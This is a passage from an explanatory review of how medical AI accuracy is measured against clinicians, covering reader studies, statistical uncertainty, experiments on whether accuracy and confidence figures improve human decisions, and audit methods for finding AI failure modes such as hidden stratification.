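Prevalence changes the share of alarms that are false, as the earlier 1,000-patient example showed. The difficulty of the cases also affects measured accuracy. CRASH Lab calls its first RadLE set "spectrum biased" because it contains the complex cases that radiologists struggle with, so the radiologists' overall score of 83% on it would be a poor estimate of their accuracy on a normal day.

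An AI's accuracy can also fall when the images come from somewhere new. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) reports that this happens frequently when slides contain unfamiliar artefacts or the tissue was processed differently. It doesn't always happen, though. One of the models tested in Iraq was trained to grade only on Swedish and Norwegian slides, yet it identified 97.1% of the slides with cancer and correctly cleared 94.5% of the benign ones. Similarly, accuracy figures from specialists at a large centre may not apply to a small hospital where one general pathologist reads everything.

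Clinicians in a reader study also work under different conditions from usual. They know their answers will not affect a patient, and they usually have no phone calls to answer or queue to clear. They may take less care or have more time than usual, so the study could understate or overstate their accuracy. A better test would use consecutive patients from the hospital that intends to use the system. The Iraqi researchers did part of this by including every eligible biopsy from about 11 years rather than only interesting ones, though the pathologists still read them outside their normal work.

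### How certain are the two figures?

A score from a sample of cases has a margin of error. For an accuracy p measured on n cases, the usual 95% margin is about:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If an AI scores 78% on 100 cases, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 86%. With 1,000 cases, the margin shrinks to under 3 points. Aclinician score of 72% on 100 cases is about as uncertain, so the AI's six-point lead could easily be luck. Testing the AI and the clinicians on the same cases usually reduces the uncertainty about the gap, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

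The human figure has a second source of uncertainty, which adding more cases does not reduce: another group of clinicians might have done better or worse. For example, the emergency department study had only two physicians. LUNA25's *Reader Study*, a benchmark for judging lung cancer risk on scans, is much stronger in this respect. Seventy-five readers completed 300 cases each, and the organisers list the readers' centres and countries.

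Small studies also produce many findings of "no significant difference", which do not show that the AI and the clinicians are equally good, though readers often take them that way. Takita and colleagues found that non-expert physicians were 0.6 points more accurate than AI, but the 95% interval ran from 14.5 points less accurate to 15.7 points more accurate. In the Iraqi study, the range for agreement was 0.61–0.90 for AI and 0.64–0.91 for pathologists. Neither result rules out a difference large enough to matter to patients.

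### The average clinician may not resemble the user

Even a precise average of clinicians' performance can mislead an individual clinician about how they compare with an AI. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested three radiologists on abdominal X-rays of children who might have a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another. The radiologists' specificities were 55%, 87.2% and 89%, and the AI's was 81.7%. Two of the three therefore had a higher specificity than the AI, although their lead was not statistically significant. The 55% figure pulled the radiologists' average down to 77.1%, which on its own would suggest that the AI raises fewer false alarms than a radiologist does. With AI help, the lowest-scoring radiologist's specificity rose by 37.6 points.

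A much larger experiment from 2024, with 140 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases, tested whether anyone could predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. The AI gave a probability for each of 15 findings, and the radiologists gave probabilities too. The researchers measured each radiologist's error as the distance, on a scale of 0 to 100, from the average judgement of five chest specialists. AI reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from a 5.6-point reduction in error to an 8.9-point increase.

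None of the following predicted these effects: years of experience, specialising in chest radiology, previous use of AI tools, or the radiologists' accuracy without AI. The result for accuracy is surprising, and it depends on which cases are used to measure it. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases will tend to do better on a second attempt, with or without AI. If researchers use the same cases to measure both her starting accuracy and her improvement, weak readers will seem to gain most. The apparent relationship was strong when the team did this and disappeared when it used separate cases.

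Newer work often finds that less experienced clinicians benefit more from AI. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports the largest gains among trainees, emergency physicians and other non-specialists. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, five clinicians working without AI had AUCs, which measure how well they ranked X-rays by risk, of 0.711 to 0.874. The average AUC of the three junior readers rose from 0.735 to 0.818 with AI.

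However, many such comparisons involve very few people. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reports the same pattern in several studies but cautions that many had only one reader in an experience group. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis of early allograft dysfunction* is an exception to the pattern. In that study, six radiologists diagnosed early problems with transplanted organs. Seniority made no significant difference to their unaided accuracy, and the senior radiologists gained more from AI.

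Experience is probably a fair guide to who will benefit from AI on some tasks, such as finding fractures, but a weak basis for advising an individual clinician. The paper reporting the 2024 experiment recommends measuring each radiologist's results with and without the AI on cases like those they will see. This is sensible but demanding, because a short test can reveal only large differences from the average. For example, a score of 75% on 50 cases has a margin of error of 12 percentage points.

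### The Human-AI card

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, put benchmark figures into a one-page summary called a Human-AI card. They used it with people recruited online, who decided whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. The AI was an object detection model. The table lists each field of the card and how the researchers filled it in for this task.

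| Field | What belongs there | Road-image card |
|---|---|---|
| AI input | What the AI uses to make its prediction | A blurry image |
| AI output | Predictions, explanations and so on | A prediction about a traffic light, a box showing its location and a confidence score |
| Source of training data | The data the AI learned from | Road images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area |
| Source of pre-training data | The data behind any earlier model the AI builds on | No entry |
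| Training objective | What the AI is trying to achieve | Detect traffic lights and other objects |
| Average AI performance | Accuracy, false alarm rate or similar | 78% accuracy |
| Average human performance | The same measures for people | 72% accuracy |
| AI versus human performance on subgroups | Results for particular kinds of case | AI accuracy only |

The card listed six subgroups:

| Kind of image | AI accuracy |
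|---|---|
| More than 5 traffic lights | 90% |
| No traffic lights | 86% |
| No cars | 83% |
| Few pedestrians | 76% |
| Daytime or overcast weather | 75% |
| 1 to 4 traffic lights | 62% |

The range from 62% to 90% is far more informative than the average of 78%, but a user would struggle to act on it because three of the subgroups depend on the number of traffic lights, and the user's task is to find out whether there are any. Similarly, a card stating that the AI does badly on small tumours does not help a radiologist who has yet to find one. Users can still learn from the subgroup results that the AI misses many images with only a few lights, so its answer of "no traffic light" deserves some doubt. They can act more directly on features they can see beforehand, such as daylight or an artefact on a slide.

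The final field is meant to show AI and human results side by side, but the road-image card included only the AI's results. A participant who read that the AI scored 62% on images with one to four lights could not tell whether people did better or worse on them.

The human average on the card also poorly predicted the participants' accuracy. The card showed the AI six points ahead of the 72% human average, but in the main experiment participants working alone scored 78.5% and the AI scored 79.0%. The AI's score hardly changed, so easier images probably don't explain the difference. The participants may have been better at the task than the people whose scores produced the 72% average. A medical card would be safer if it also named the reference standard and stated who the humans were, how many took part and how many cases they read.

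### A worked example with 100 cases

An invented example shows why it is useful to report subgroup accuracy for both the AI and the clinician. A pathologist and an AI system each grade 100 biopsies, of which 80 are routine and 20 contain artefacts. The AI correctly grades 90% of the routine biopsies and 40% of those with artefacts. The pathologist correctly grades 75% of each kind.

| Policy | Correct on 80 routine cases | Correct on 20 cases with artefacts | Total correct |
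|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Pathologist alone | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Follow the AI only on routine cases | 72 | 15 | 87 |

A card with only the averages would show 80% accuracy for the AI and 75% for the pathologist. The obvious conclusion would be to follow the AI every time, but that policy would give seven fewer correct grades than the best of the three policies.

The averages also depend on how often artefacts appear at each hospital. If they appeared in 30% of cases, the AI and the pathologist would both average 75%. If they appeared in half, the AI would average 65% and look worse than the pathologist. Following the AI only on routine cases would still be the best policy at all three hospitals, provided that accuracy within each subgroup stayed the same.

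The best policy also depends on the user. A trainee who is right on 60% of routine cases and 30% of those with artefacts should follow the AI on both, even though it is wrong on most cases with artefacts. A specialist who scores 95% and 85% would get 93 cases right alone but only 89 if she followed the AI on the routine ones. An accurate warning that the AI is weak on artefacts would lead the trainee to get fewer cases right if he acted on it.

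The policy also depends on the pathologist recognising artefacts. If she mistook half of the affected slides for routine ones and followed the AI on those, she could expect 83.5 correct grades instead of 87.

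## Do accuracy figures lead to better decisions?

Even a fair and precise accuracy figure is only worth showing to clinicians if it helps them make better decisions. One of the more detailed tests of this, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), used laypeople. It asked 272 US adults, recruited online, to predict whether various people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers chose this task partly because, unlike medical diagnosis, it needs no expert knowledge.

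Participants saw a table of facts about each person, including age, education, type of employer and weekly working hours. The AI was a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it was right about 80% of the people it had not seen before. Each participant did ten practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after every decision whether it was correct. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 40. Five groups saw different information:

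| What the group saw | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, after reading that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, the 80% figure and the AI's accuracy on similar people (local accuracy) | 81.5% |

Only the groups that saw confidence or local accuracy did significantly better than the group without AI. Their gains were small. A score of 82.5% is 33 correct decisions out of 40, compared with about 31 without AI. A participant who copied the AI every time would have scored 80%, slightly more than the average participant who knew the AI was 80% accurate.

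The experiment doesn't show that local accuracy is better than the 80% figure, because the 1.9-point difference between those two groups (about 55 people each) was within the margin of error of around 3.4 points. It also doesn't show that the 80% figure is useless, since a real improvement of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed. The comparison with no AI is further weakened because the researchers randomly assigned people to the four AI groups but collected the data from the group without AI in a separate batch.

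### Did people follow the right advice?

Average scores don't show whether participants followed the AI more when it was right or followed it more overall. So Behzad and colleagues also counted how often people's decisions matched the AI's, and reported the results as changes in odds. Someone who follows 90% of the AI's right answers has odds of 9 to 1 of following a right answer.

The researchers also selected the AI's errors so that confidence and local accuracy were both below 80% for half of them, which correctly suggested caution, and both above 80% for the other half, which was misleading. The table shows how each kind of information changed the odds of following the AI, compared with seeing its answer alone.

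| Added information | AI right | AI wrong, case figures low | AI wrong, case figures high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% figure | +32% | +38% | +31% |
| Confidence | +106% | −39% | +179% |
| Local accuracy | +123% | −45% | +88% |

The 80% figure raised the odds of following correct advice by 32% and the odds of following incorrect advice, with both kinds of error combined, by 33%. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but this does not show that people could tell correct advice from incorrect. The AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, so the estimate for correct advice was more precise. The effect on incorrect advice could plausibly have been anything from a slight fall in the odds to a rise of more than 80%. The figure most likely made people follow the AI more in general.

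A hypothetical example shows why giving participants an accuracy figure does little to improve their own accuracy. Suppose a participant follows 90% of the AI's correct advice and 70% of its wrong advice. Being told that the AI is 80% accurate then raises her odds of following each kind by a third, so she follows 92% of the correct advice and 76% of the wrong advice. Over 40 cases, she gains about 0.7 correct decisions and loses about 0.5, so her score barely changes.

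Confidence and local accuracy figures did change which advice people followed, and every effect in those two rows was statistically significant. People followed wrong advice less often when the figure was low and more often when it was high. These effects roughly cancelled out across all the AI's errors, so most of the benefit came from people accepting more correct advice.

That balance depends on the researchers' choice to make half of the errors misleading. Local accuracy would help more than it did here if a hospital's system gave low figures on nearly all its errors, and it could do harm if most of the errors came with high figures.

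### How local accuracy works, and why it can mislead

Confidence comes from the model's own calculations. For local accuracy, the researchers built a second model to predict the first one's mistakes:

1. They ran the income model on its training data and labelled each prediction right or wrong.
2. The model was right on 90% of this data, so they balanced it to contain equal numbers of right and wrong predictions.
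3. They trained a decision tree to predict, from a person's attributes, whether the income model would be wrong. The tree asks a series of questions, such as whether someone is above a certain age, and sorts people into groups by their answers.
4. For each group, they worked out the share of people whose income the model had predicted correctly. Participants saw this share, 82.5% for example, as the AI's accuracy for "similar individuals".

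The full tree had 517 nodes and was up to ten questions deep. The researchers considered showing it to participants but decided it would overwhelm them. The tree was 66% accurate at predicting whether the income model was right. Guessing on balanced data would be 50% accurate, so the tree's warnings were useful but weak.

Even a perfect local accuracy figure would sometimes reassure people wrongly. If the AI is right for 90% of a group, one person in ten in that group gets a wrong answer with "90%" beside it, and nobody can tell from the figure which people those are.

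The tree can also group people only by the attributes it was given. Suppose a hospital built one from patients' age, sex and type of scanner. The tree might show 95% beside an X-ray with an obvious artefact, because it had no information about artefacts. A radiologist who saw the artefact would have good reason to doubt the figure.

Local accuracy figures are also imprecise when they come from small groups. A local accuracy of 82.5% from 40 past cases has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If developers narrow the groups so that past cases resemble the current one more closely, each group will contain fewer cases. Developers also need to calculate the figure on cases that the AI did not learn from. The income model scored 90% on its training data and 80% on new data, so local figures from the training data would probably be too high.

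### From income predictions to advice for physicians

The same team, joined by Alison Butler of Harbor UCLA Medical Center, has since used the experiment to make recommendations for medicine. Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Confidence Scores* that physicians need to know how reliable a system is on cases like the current one. Their evidence is a study of 272 participants, none of them clinicians, which matches the income experiment.

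In the original results, when the AI was wrong and the accuracy figures were high, people who saw local accuracy had 88% higher odds of following the wrong advice than people who saw only the AI's answer. These results are evidence against the claim in the article's abstract that local accuracy was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident".

Local accuracy was never low enough to warn anyone of a confident mistake, because the researchers had selected only cases where confidence and local accuracy fell on the same side of 80%. A more defensible claim is that local accuracy misled people less than confidence did (88% against 179%), but that difference was not statistically significant either.

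The abstract also states that overall accuracy "did not improve decisions at all", but a non-significant difference cannot support so strong a claim. Gurney and colleagues further suggest that calibration comes from exposure and not from explanation, because participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the AI better. That may be true, but the experiment did not test exposure, since every group saw the same number of cases.

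Physicians may well benefit from accuracy figures for similar patients, but this needs testing with physicians because their task differs from the one in the income experiment. Every error in that experiment counted the same, whereas a missed cancer and a false alarm have different consequences. Participants also found out immediately whether they were right, which radiologists rarely do.

### Stated accuracy and experience

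The 80% figure may have added so little partly because that immediate feedback let participants work out roughly how accurate the AI was. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, separated the accuracy people read about from the accuracy they observe. In their first experiment, 1,994 laypeople predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. Each layperson gave an answer, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer.

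Some people read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and others read no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, but people who had read 90% or 95% generally switched to the model's answer more often than the rest.

After 20 cases, everyone learned that the model had been right 80% of the time. The stated accuracy then explained 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched, down from about 6%. In a second experiment, with 757 people, a stated accuracy of 60% or 90% made no significant difference once people had seen the model get only 55% right. In a third, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracies were further apart, at 50% and 90%, and they still had an effect after the same poor performance.

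Yin and colleagues found that a stated accuracy figure can change how often people follow identical advice, and that a short period of using the model can override much of this effect. They didn't separate right advice from wrong, so their results don't show whether people relied on the model more appropriately.

Whether that is good depends on which evidence is better. If a hospital's patients differ from those in the developer's test, clinicians should give weight to what they see. But 20 cases are a small sample. An AI system that is right 80% of the time will get 13 or fewer of its first 20 cases right about 9% of the time, and clinicians who see that run may wrongly conclude that the system is poor. An accuracy figure from 1,000 similar patients would help correct that impression.

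### What physicians do with an accuracy figure

In a survey experiment in late 2025, Danish primary care physicians responded differently to two sources of test results with the same stated accuracy. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 physicians written cases of patients with a suspected urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. The result came from a dipstick, a familiar urine test, for some physicians and from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical records for others. Both groups read that their source had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%.

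These figures determine how far a result should move the estimated chance of infection. Suppose 50 of 100 patients are infected. A positive result would appear for 40 of the infected patients and 20 of the others, so it raises the estimate from 50% to 67% (40 in 60). A negative result would appear for 10 infected patients and 30 others, so it moves the estimate further, from 50% to 25% (10 in 40).

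Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, but by 41% less after an AI result. Of those with the AI tool, 34% changed their estimates by less than three points in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. Some of the others misinterpreted the AI results. Physicians correctly gave extra weight to negative dipstick results, but treated positive and negative AI results as equally informative. As a result, they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

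Low expectations of the AI's accuracy don't seem to explain the gap. Before reading the figures, physicians estimated the dipstick's sensitivity at 76% and its specificity at 50% on average, so the AI's stated accuracy was higher than their estimate for a test they already used.

Some of the caution may have been reasonable. The AI used patients' diagnoses and prescriptions, some of which the physicians had already read in the case description. A physician who suspected this overlap would be right to adjust her estimate less. However, physicians were not good at allowing for overlap when the researchers tested it. In a later part of the survey, they saw both the AI result and the dipstick result, and some read that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. Those physicians still changed their estimates almost as much as physicians who believed the two results were independent.

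Huang and colleagues used hypothetical cases, so they could compare the physicians' responses with the mathematically correct response but not with a real patient's condition. Every physician received an accuracy figure, so the results also don't show how they would have responded without one. In the later part of the survey, physicians responded more strongly to positive results when the AI's stated sensitivity and specificity were 90% and 70% instead of 80% and 60%. This suggests they paid attention to the numbers, although the groups had also seen different tools beforehand.

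A second physician study, *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), did vary the amount of information. It surveyed 420 US family and internal medicine physicians about an imaginary tool that advised on prescribing an antidepressant or referring a patient for an ADHD assessment. Half of the information conditions used a five-sentence description. The other half used ten sentences, adding where the developers had built the tool, what data it had learned from and its AUC, the measure of ranking that Dutch clinicians had found hard to apply.

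The longer description did not significantly affect physicians' confidence in their decisions or how much they thought the tool had improved care. This is weak evidence against accuracy figures in general, because the AUC was only one of several details in the description, and the physicians rated their own confidence, which may not match the quality of their decisions.

### Does it help to show how well people do?

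A human benchmark might give accuracy figures the context they lack. The speed-dating experiments gave each participant a simple personal benchmark by showing them their own score beside the model's halfway through. Only 68 of the 1,994 people in the first experiment had matched or beaten the model. On average, participants then followed the model more, including those who had read that it was 95% accurate and had just seen it score 80%.

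To find out why, Yin and colleagues looked at people whose own score was above the model's stated accuracy but below its observed accuracy. For example, someone might have been told the model was 60% accurate, scored 70% themselves and then seen the model score 80%. These people also tended to follow the model more afterwards, which is consistent with them comparing their own scores with the model's. But everyone saw both scores, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of people seeing their own score.

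Ma and colleagues went further and estimated each person's chance of being right on each case. Their participants, also laypeople predicting incomes, first judged 20 cases alone. A program turned their answers into if-then rules, which they could edit to match how they thought they had decided. For each new case, the program found ten similar past cases with known answers, applied the person's rules to them and checked the results:

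estimated chance = average over the ten cases of [w × result + (1 − w) × 0.5]

The result is 1 if the rules give the correct answer and 0 if they don't. The weight w is 2 ÷ (2 + distance), so a less similar past case pulls the estimate towards 50%, the chance of guessing correctly. If all ten cases have a weight of 0.5 and the rules are right on eight of them, the estimate is 65%.

In a test with 30 people, the estimates correlated moderately (0.48) with people's actual accuracy. People's own confidence was a worse predictor, with no significant relationship to their accuracy in a separate small test.

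The main experiment had 289 valid participants and an AI that was right 70% of the time. People working alone scored 72.1%, and people who saw the AI's answer with its confidence scored 72.0%. A third group also saw an estimate of their own chance of being right and were told whether they or the AI was more likely to be right. They scored 75.8%.

The difference between the last two groups comes closest here to testing the effect of a human accuracy figure. It was not quite significant (p = 0.078), and the added sentence was close to an instruction about whom to follow. Most of the apparent benefit came from people rejecting wrong advice. A fourth group scored 76.7% without seeing any estimates. The program asked them to answer before seeing the AI's advice whenever it estimated that they were more likely than the AI to be right.

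People used the estimates in different ways. Of the 59 who saw them, 19 said they followed whichever side had the higher estimated chance of being right, and 15 ignored the figures. Fourteen doubted that a program could estimate their ability, and five lost confidence when their own figure was low. Ma and colleagues warn that physicians could become falsely confident if such a system overestimated their ability. Medicine would also need a different way to produce the estimates, because a pathologist's reading of a slide is much more complex than a few rules about age and working hours.

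Most human benchmarks are far less personal and give one average for every reader and every case. Brief searches of PubMed, recent preprints and the web found no experiment with clinicians or laypeople that varied only this average, though one may exist. The Human-AI card combined a human average with other figures, so any effect it had could not be attributed to the average alone.

We therefore don't know whether a human benchmark improves clinicians' decisions, and it could plausibly help or harm them. A therapist who wants an AI to be 90% accurate might accept one at 80% after learning that her colleagues also score 80%, and so stop rejecting good advice. She might also accept more of its bad advice, as people apparently did after reading the 80% figure in the income experiment. A specialist who is much better than the average clinician could defer to the AI too often, while a weaker clinician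 who assumes she is above average could ignore the benchmark altogether.

An experiment could settle much of this by giving two randomly chosen groups of clinicians the same AI system, cases and accuracy figure, but showing only one group the human average. The participants would have to be clinicians because, as Raees and Papangelis warn, results from crowd workers may not carry over to the people who will use a system. The groups would also need to be large. With about 55 people per group, as in the income experiment, a study can reliably detect only differences of at least around five points. Recording answers before and after the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did, would show whether the benchmark changed which advice clinicians followed.

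## How are an AI system's likely failures found and labelled?

Labelled edge cases are meant to help a clinician decide which cases to doubt, which a human average shown beside an AI's accuracy doesn't do. But someone has to find them first. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes an error, which may happen only once, from a failure mode, which is a tendency to go wrong under certain conditions. Only failure modes are worth labelling, because a clinician can watch for those conditions.

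An AI system's average score can hide its failures. The diagnosis "lung cancer" covers tumours that are dense or faint, central or near the lung's edge, and a system can do badly on one kind with little effect on its overall score. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this hidden stratification, and found performance gaps of up to 20% on clinically important groups. The hidden group may be the most important one, because serious forms of a disease are often rarer than mild ones.

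### Naming difficult cases in advance

The most direct method is to ask a clinician which cases are likely to be hard and mark them in the test set. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, did this with hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, sorting the fractures by location and appearance. An existing AI model found 98.1% of all 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 across the neck of the thigh bone.

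Auditors can score possible failures to decide which to investigate first. In a later audit of the hip fracture model, which Liu, Glocker and colleagues use as their example, the auditors scored each possible failure from 1 to 4 for both severity and frequency. A severity of 4 meant that the failure could injure or kill a patient, and a frequency of 4 meant that it could happen several times a day. The combined score does not measure the system's safety.

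A list made in advance can contain only what its author thinks of. One prostate model, for example, marked half of a single gland as cancerous, an error nobody would have listed. Detailed lists also take a lot of labelling, because an expert has to go through the images again for every extra feature.

### Breaking accuracy down by known groups

Hospital records already include some details useful for grouping patients, such as age and sex, so developers can compare accuracy across these groups with little extra work. The hip fracture audit, *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), did this for the model and five radiologists, using the same 400 X-rays, half of them with fractures. The table shows some of the AUCs, which measure how well the model and the radiologists ranked fractures above healthy hips.

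| Group | X-rays | AI model | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| Patients over 80 | 225 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| Severely displaced fractures | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Subtle fractures | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

Subtle fractures were the only group in the audit on which the radiologists did better than the model, and there were only nine of them.

The AUC measures how well the model ranks fractures above non-fractures, so it can be 1.000 for a group even if the model misses a fracture in that group at the cut-off the hospital uses. This seems to have happened here, since the model missed one fracture in which the bone was far out of place, although its AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. Sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off in use would make better labels.

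### Reviewing the errors

Auditors can also start from the mistakes and look for what they have in common. The hip fracture model made ten errors on the 400 X-rays: nine missed fractures and one false alarm. A radiologist reviewed all ten and noticed that abnormal bones appeared unusually often. The team then searched the whole set and found six X-rays with severe deformities or signs of Paget's disease, which disturbs bone growth. The model was wrong on three of those six (50%), compared with 2.5% of all the X-rays. The team had not defined a group for abnormal bones beforehand.

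An error review can also show that a model has learned to use an irrelevant feature of the image. In the 2019 work on hidden stratification, a radiologist reviewed the errors of a widely copied chest X-ray model. One of the model's tasks was to detect pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make the lung collapse. The radiologist noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out.

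About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set contained a drain. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, but the overall figure of 0.87 hid the difference. The most likely explanation is that the model had partly learned to detect the drain, which is the treatment. Such a model would be least useful for untreated patients, who need it most because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and patients with a drain already have a diagnosis. A clinician who knew about the drains would know to give less weight to an all-clear on an X-ray without a drain.

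These reviews used test sets with known answers. After a hospital starts using a system, auditors can add the errors that staff report, but they often don't have a correct answer for every patient. Liu, Glocker and colleagues suggest using records of harmful incidents and user feedback, and stating their limits clearly. A hospital will probably hear about a missed hip fracture if the patient returns in pain, but it may never hear about a false alarm that a doctor dismissed in a few seconds. Reports can show that a weakness exists but not how common it is. Estimating its frequency requires checking a random sample of cases, including those where the AI and the clinician agreed.

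### Algorithms that search for unnamed groups

Lists and error reviews both depend on a person noticing a pattern. Clustering algorithms can help by sorting similar images into groups. Auditors can then compare the groups' error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the pneumothorax images, using the numbers that the model computed from each image. Drains appeared in 17% of images in a high-error group and 84% in a low-error group. A radiologist who looked through both groups would have had a good chance of spotting the difference. The method was much less helpful for X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, where metal implants appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

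More recent algorithms find larger gaps. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used a modified version of DOMINO, which groups images by both their appearance and the model's predictions. On chest X-rays, it found groups in which a model for detecting enlarged hearts was less than 60% accurate, compared with around 90% in most groups. Breaking the results down by recorded attributes such as age, sex and other diseases did not reveal any group with accuracy that low.

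On photographs of skin lesions, the same method found a group of 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers in which the model was only 5% accurate, so the model must have called at least 680 of the harmless lesions malignant. Part of this low accuracy may come from how the method forms groups. If it groups images that the model called malignant, and cancer is rare, most of the group will be false alarms even if the model has no special weakness on those images. The same problem made 92% of alarms false in the earlier example of 1,000 patients. A label would be useful only if the lesions also shared some visible feature. Bissoto and colleagues found that their groups of skin lesions matched features such as colour and size fairly well, but the chest X-ray groups didn't match any of the recorded attributes.

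A developer can use an unnamed group of failures to retrain the model on similar images, but a clinician needs to know what to look for. Three teams worked on this problem in 2026.

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with attributes that already have names, such as the patient's age band or the quality of the image. A program estimates missing attributes from the image itself, and a small set of fully labelled cases helps correct the estimates. The resulting groups are easy to describe, but the method can only find failures related to attributes that somebody chose.

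Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, use words from radiology reports and image records to help explain a model's errors. They deliberately trained flawed chest X-ray models so they would know what the search should find. One model had learned a false association between medical devices and the absence of pneumothorax. The words that stood out among its errors included "tube" and "line", which a radiologist would understand at once. Another had learned from faulty labels on frontal X-rays, and the most distinctive word among its errors was "portable". Portable machines usually take frontal views, so the word is a real clue, but it needs an expert to interpret it, because someone who took it literally might write a label about the machine.

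Some failures may have no useful name. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped chest X-rays by the balance of broad shading and fine detail in each image. The classification models performed differently across these groups, and neither visible features nor patients' demographics readily explained why. A radiologist could not apply such a label by eye, so the software would have to calculate it and show a warning on the affected images.

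### How IntegrAI finds regions and describes them

All these methods look for places where the AI is wrong. Mozannar and colleagues, whose Human-AI card listed accuracy by subgroup, designed a method called IntegrAI to find places where people use the AI badly. It works as follows:

1. Researchers collect the correct answer, the AI's answer and a person's unaided answer for each case. They also record whether people relied on the AI when they had it. For the traffic light task, 25 people recruited online supplied the human data.
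2. A model called CLIP, trained on pictures and their captions, converts each image into a list of numbers. These numbers place the image as a point in a space where images with similar descriptions lie close together.
3. The program searches for a region of this space, defined by a centre and a radius, where people would do better if they followed a single rule: either use the AI's answer or ignore it. The AI's answer also helps define the region, so a rule can apply only when the AI reports a traffic light, for example.
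4. The search penalises regions that are too small or too large, and those where the same choice is not best for most cases. It rejects any region whose gain is below a set minimum.
5. The program adds regions one at a time. Where regions overlap, the majority rule applies, and outside them people carry on as before.
6. A language model describes each region in words.

The gain is the number of errors that people would avoid by following the rule instead of their usual habits. For a region N, the formula is:

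G(N) = Σ [ℓ(correct answer, usual decision) − ℓ(correct answer, decision under the rule)]

The sum covers every case in the region, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one. Suppose a region contains 40 X-rays with artefacts. Radiologists using the AI in their usual way get 12 wrong, but they would get 5 wrong if they ignored it. The gain from the rule "ignore the AI here" is 12 − 5, or 7. In the tests of IntegrAI, the minimum gain was 2. With a consistency requirement of 80%, ignoring the AI would also have to be no worse than using it on 32 of the 40 X-rays.

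To describe a region, the program gives a language model the captions of 15 images from inside it and 5 from outside. It then compares the description with all the images and picks two counterexamples: the image outside the region that fits the description best and the image inside that fits it worst. The language model receives these as well and writes a new description.

One region contained night-time images of highways without cars. The first description mentioned highways, night and various kinds of weather, but not the lack of cars, because captions mention cars only when they are present. The program then found an image from outside the region that resembled the description but showed a busy city street at night. After two rounds of corrections, the description referred to a "clear and uncongested highway during the night". Contrasting examples also helped in a separate test, where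 the program described a set of photographs that all contained apples as "apple" when it was given images from outside the set, but only as "fruit" when it was not.

### How well IntegrAI performed in tests

Mozannar and colleagues compared IntegrAI with three other methods of finding regions, allowing ten regions per method. The table shows the share of new cases that a person would get wrong by following the resulting rules exactly.

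| Method | Road images | Exam questions | Sentiment of texts | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntegrAI | 17.8% | 45.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% |
| DOMINO | 18.9% | 48.1% | 20.0% | 22.7% |
| K-means clustering | 19.0% | 45.3% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| The team's earlier method | 18.9% | 46.1% | 20.0% | 23.8% |

On road images, IntegrAI's rules would prevent about one more error in every 100 cases than the other methods' rules. On the other tasks, at least one other method did about as well. These figures are calculations for an ideal user, not results from people. For this comparison, the researchers switched off the consistency requirement and assumed that people's existing reliance on the AI was random. Both choices make the comparison weak evidence of how well the full method would work with real users' habits.

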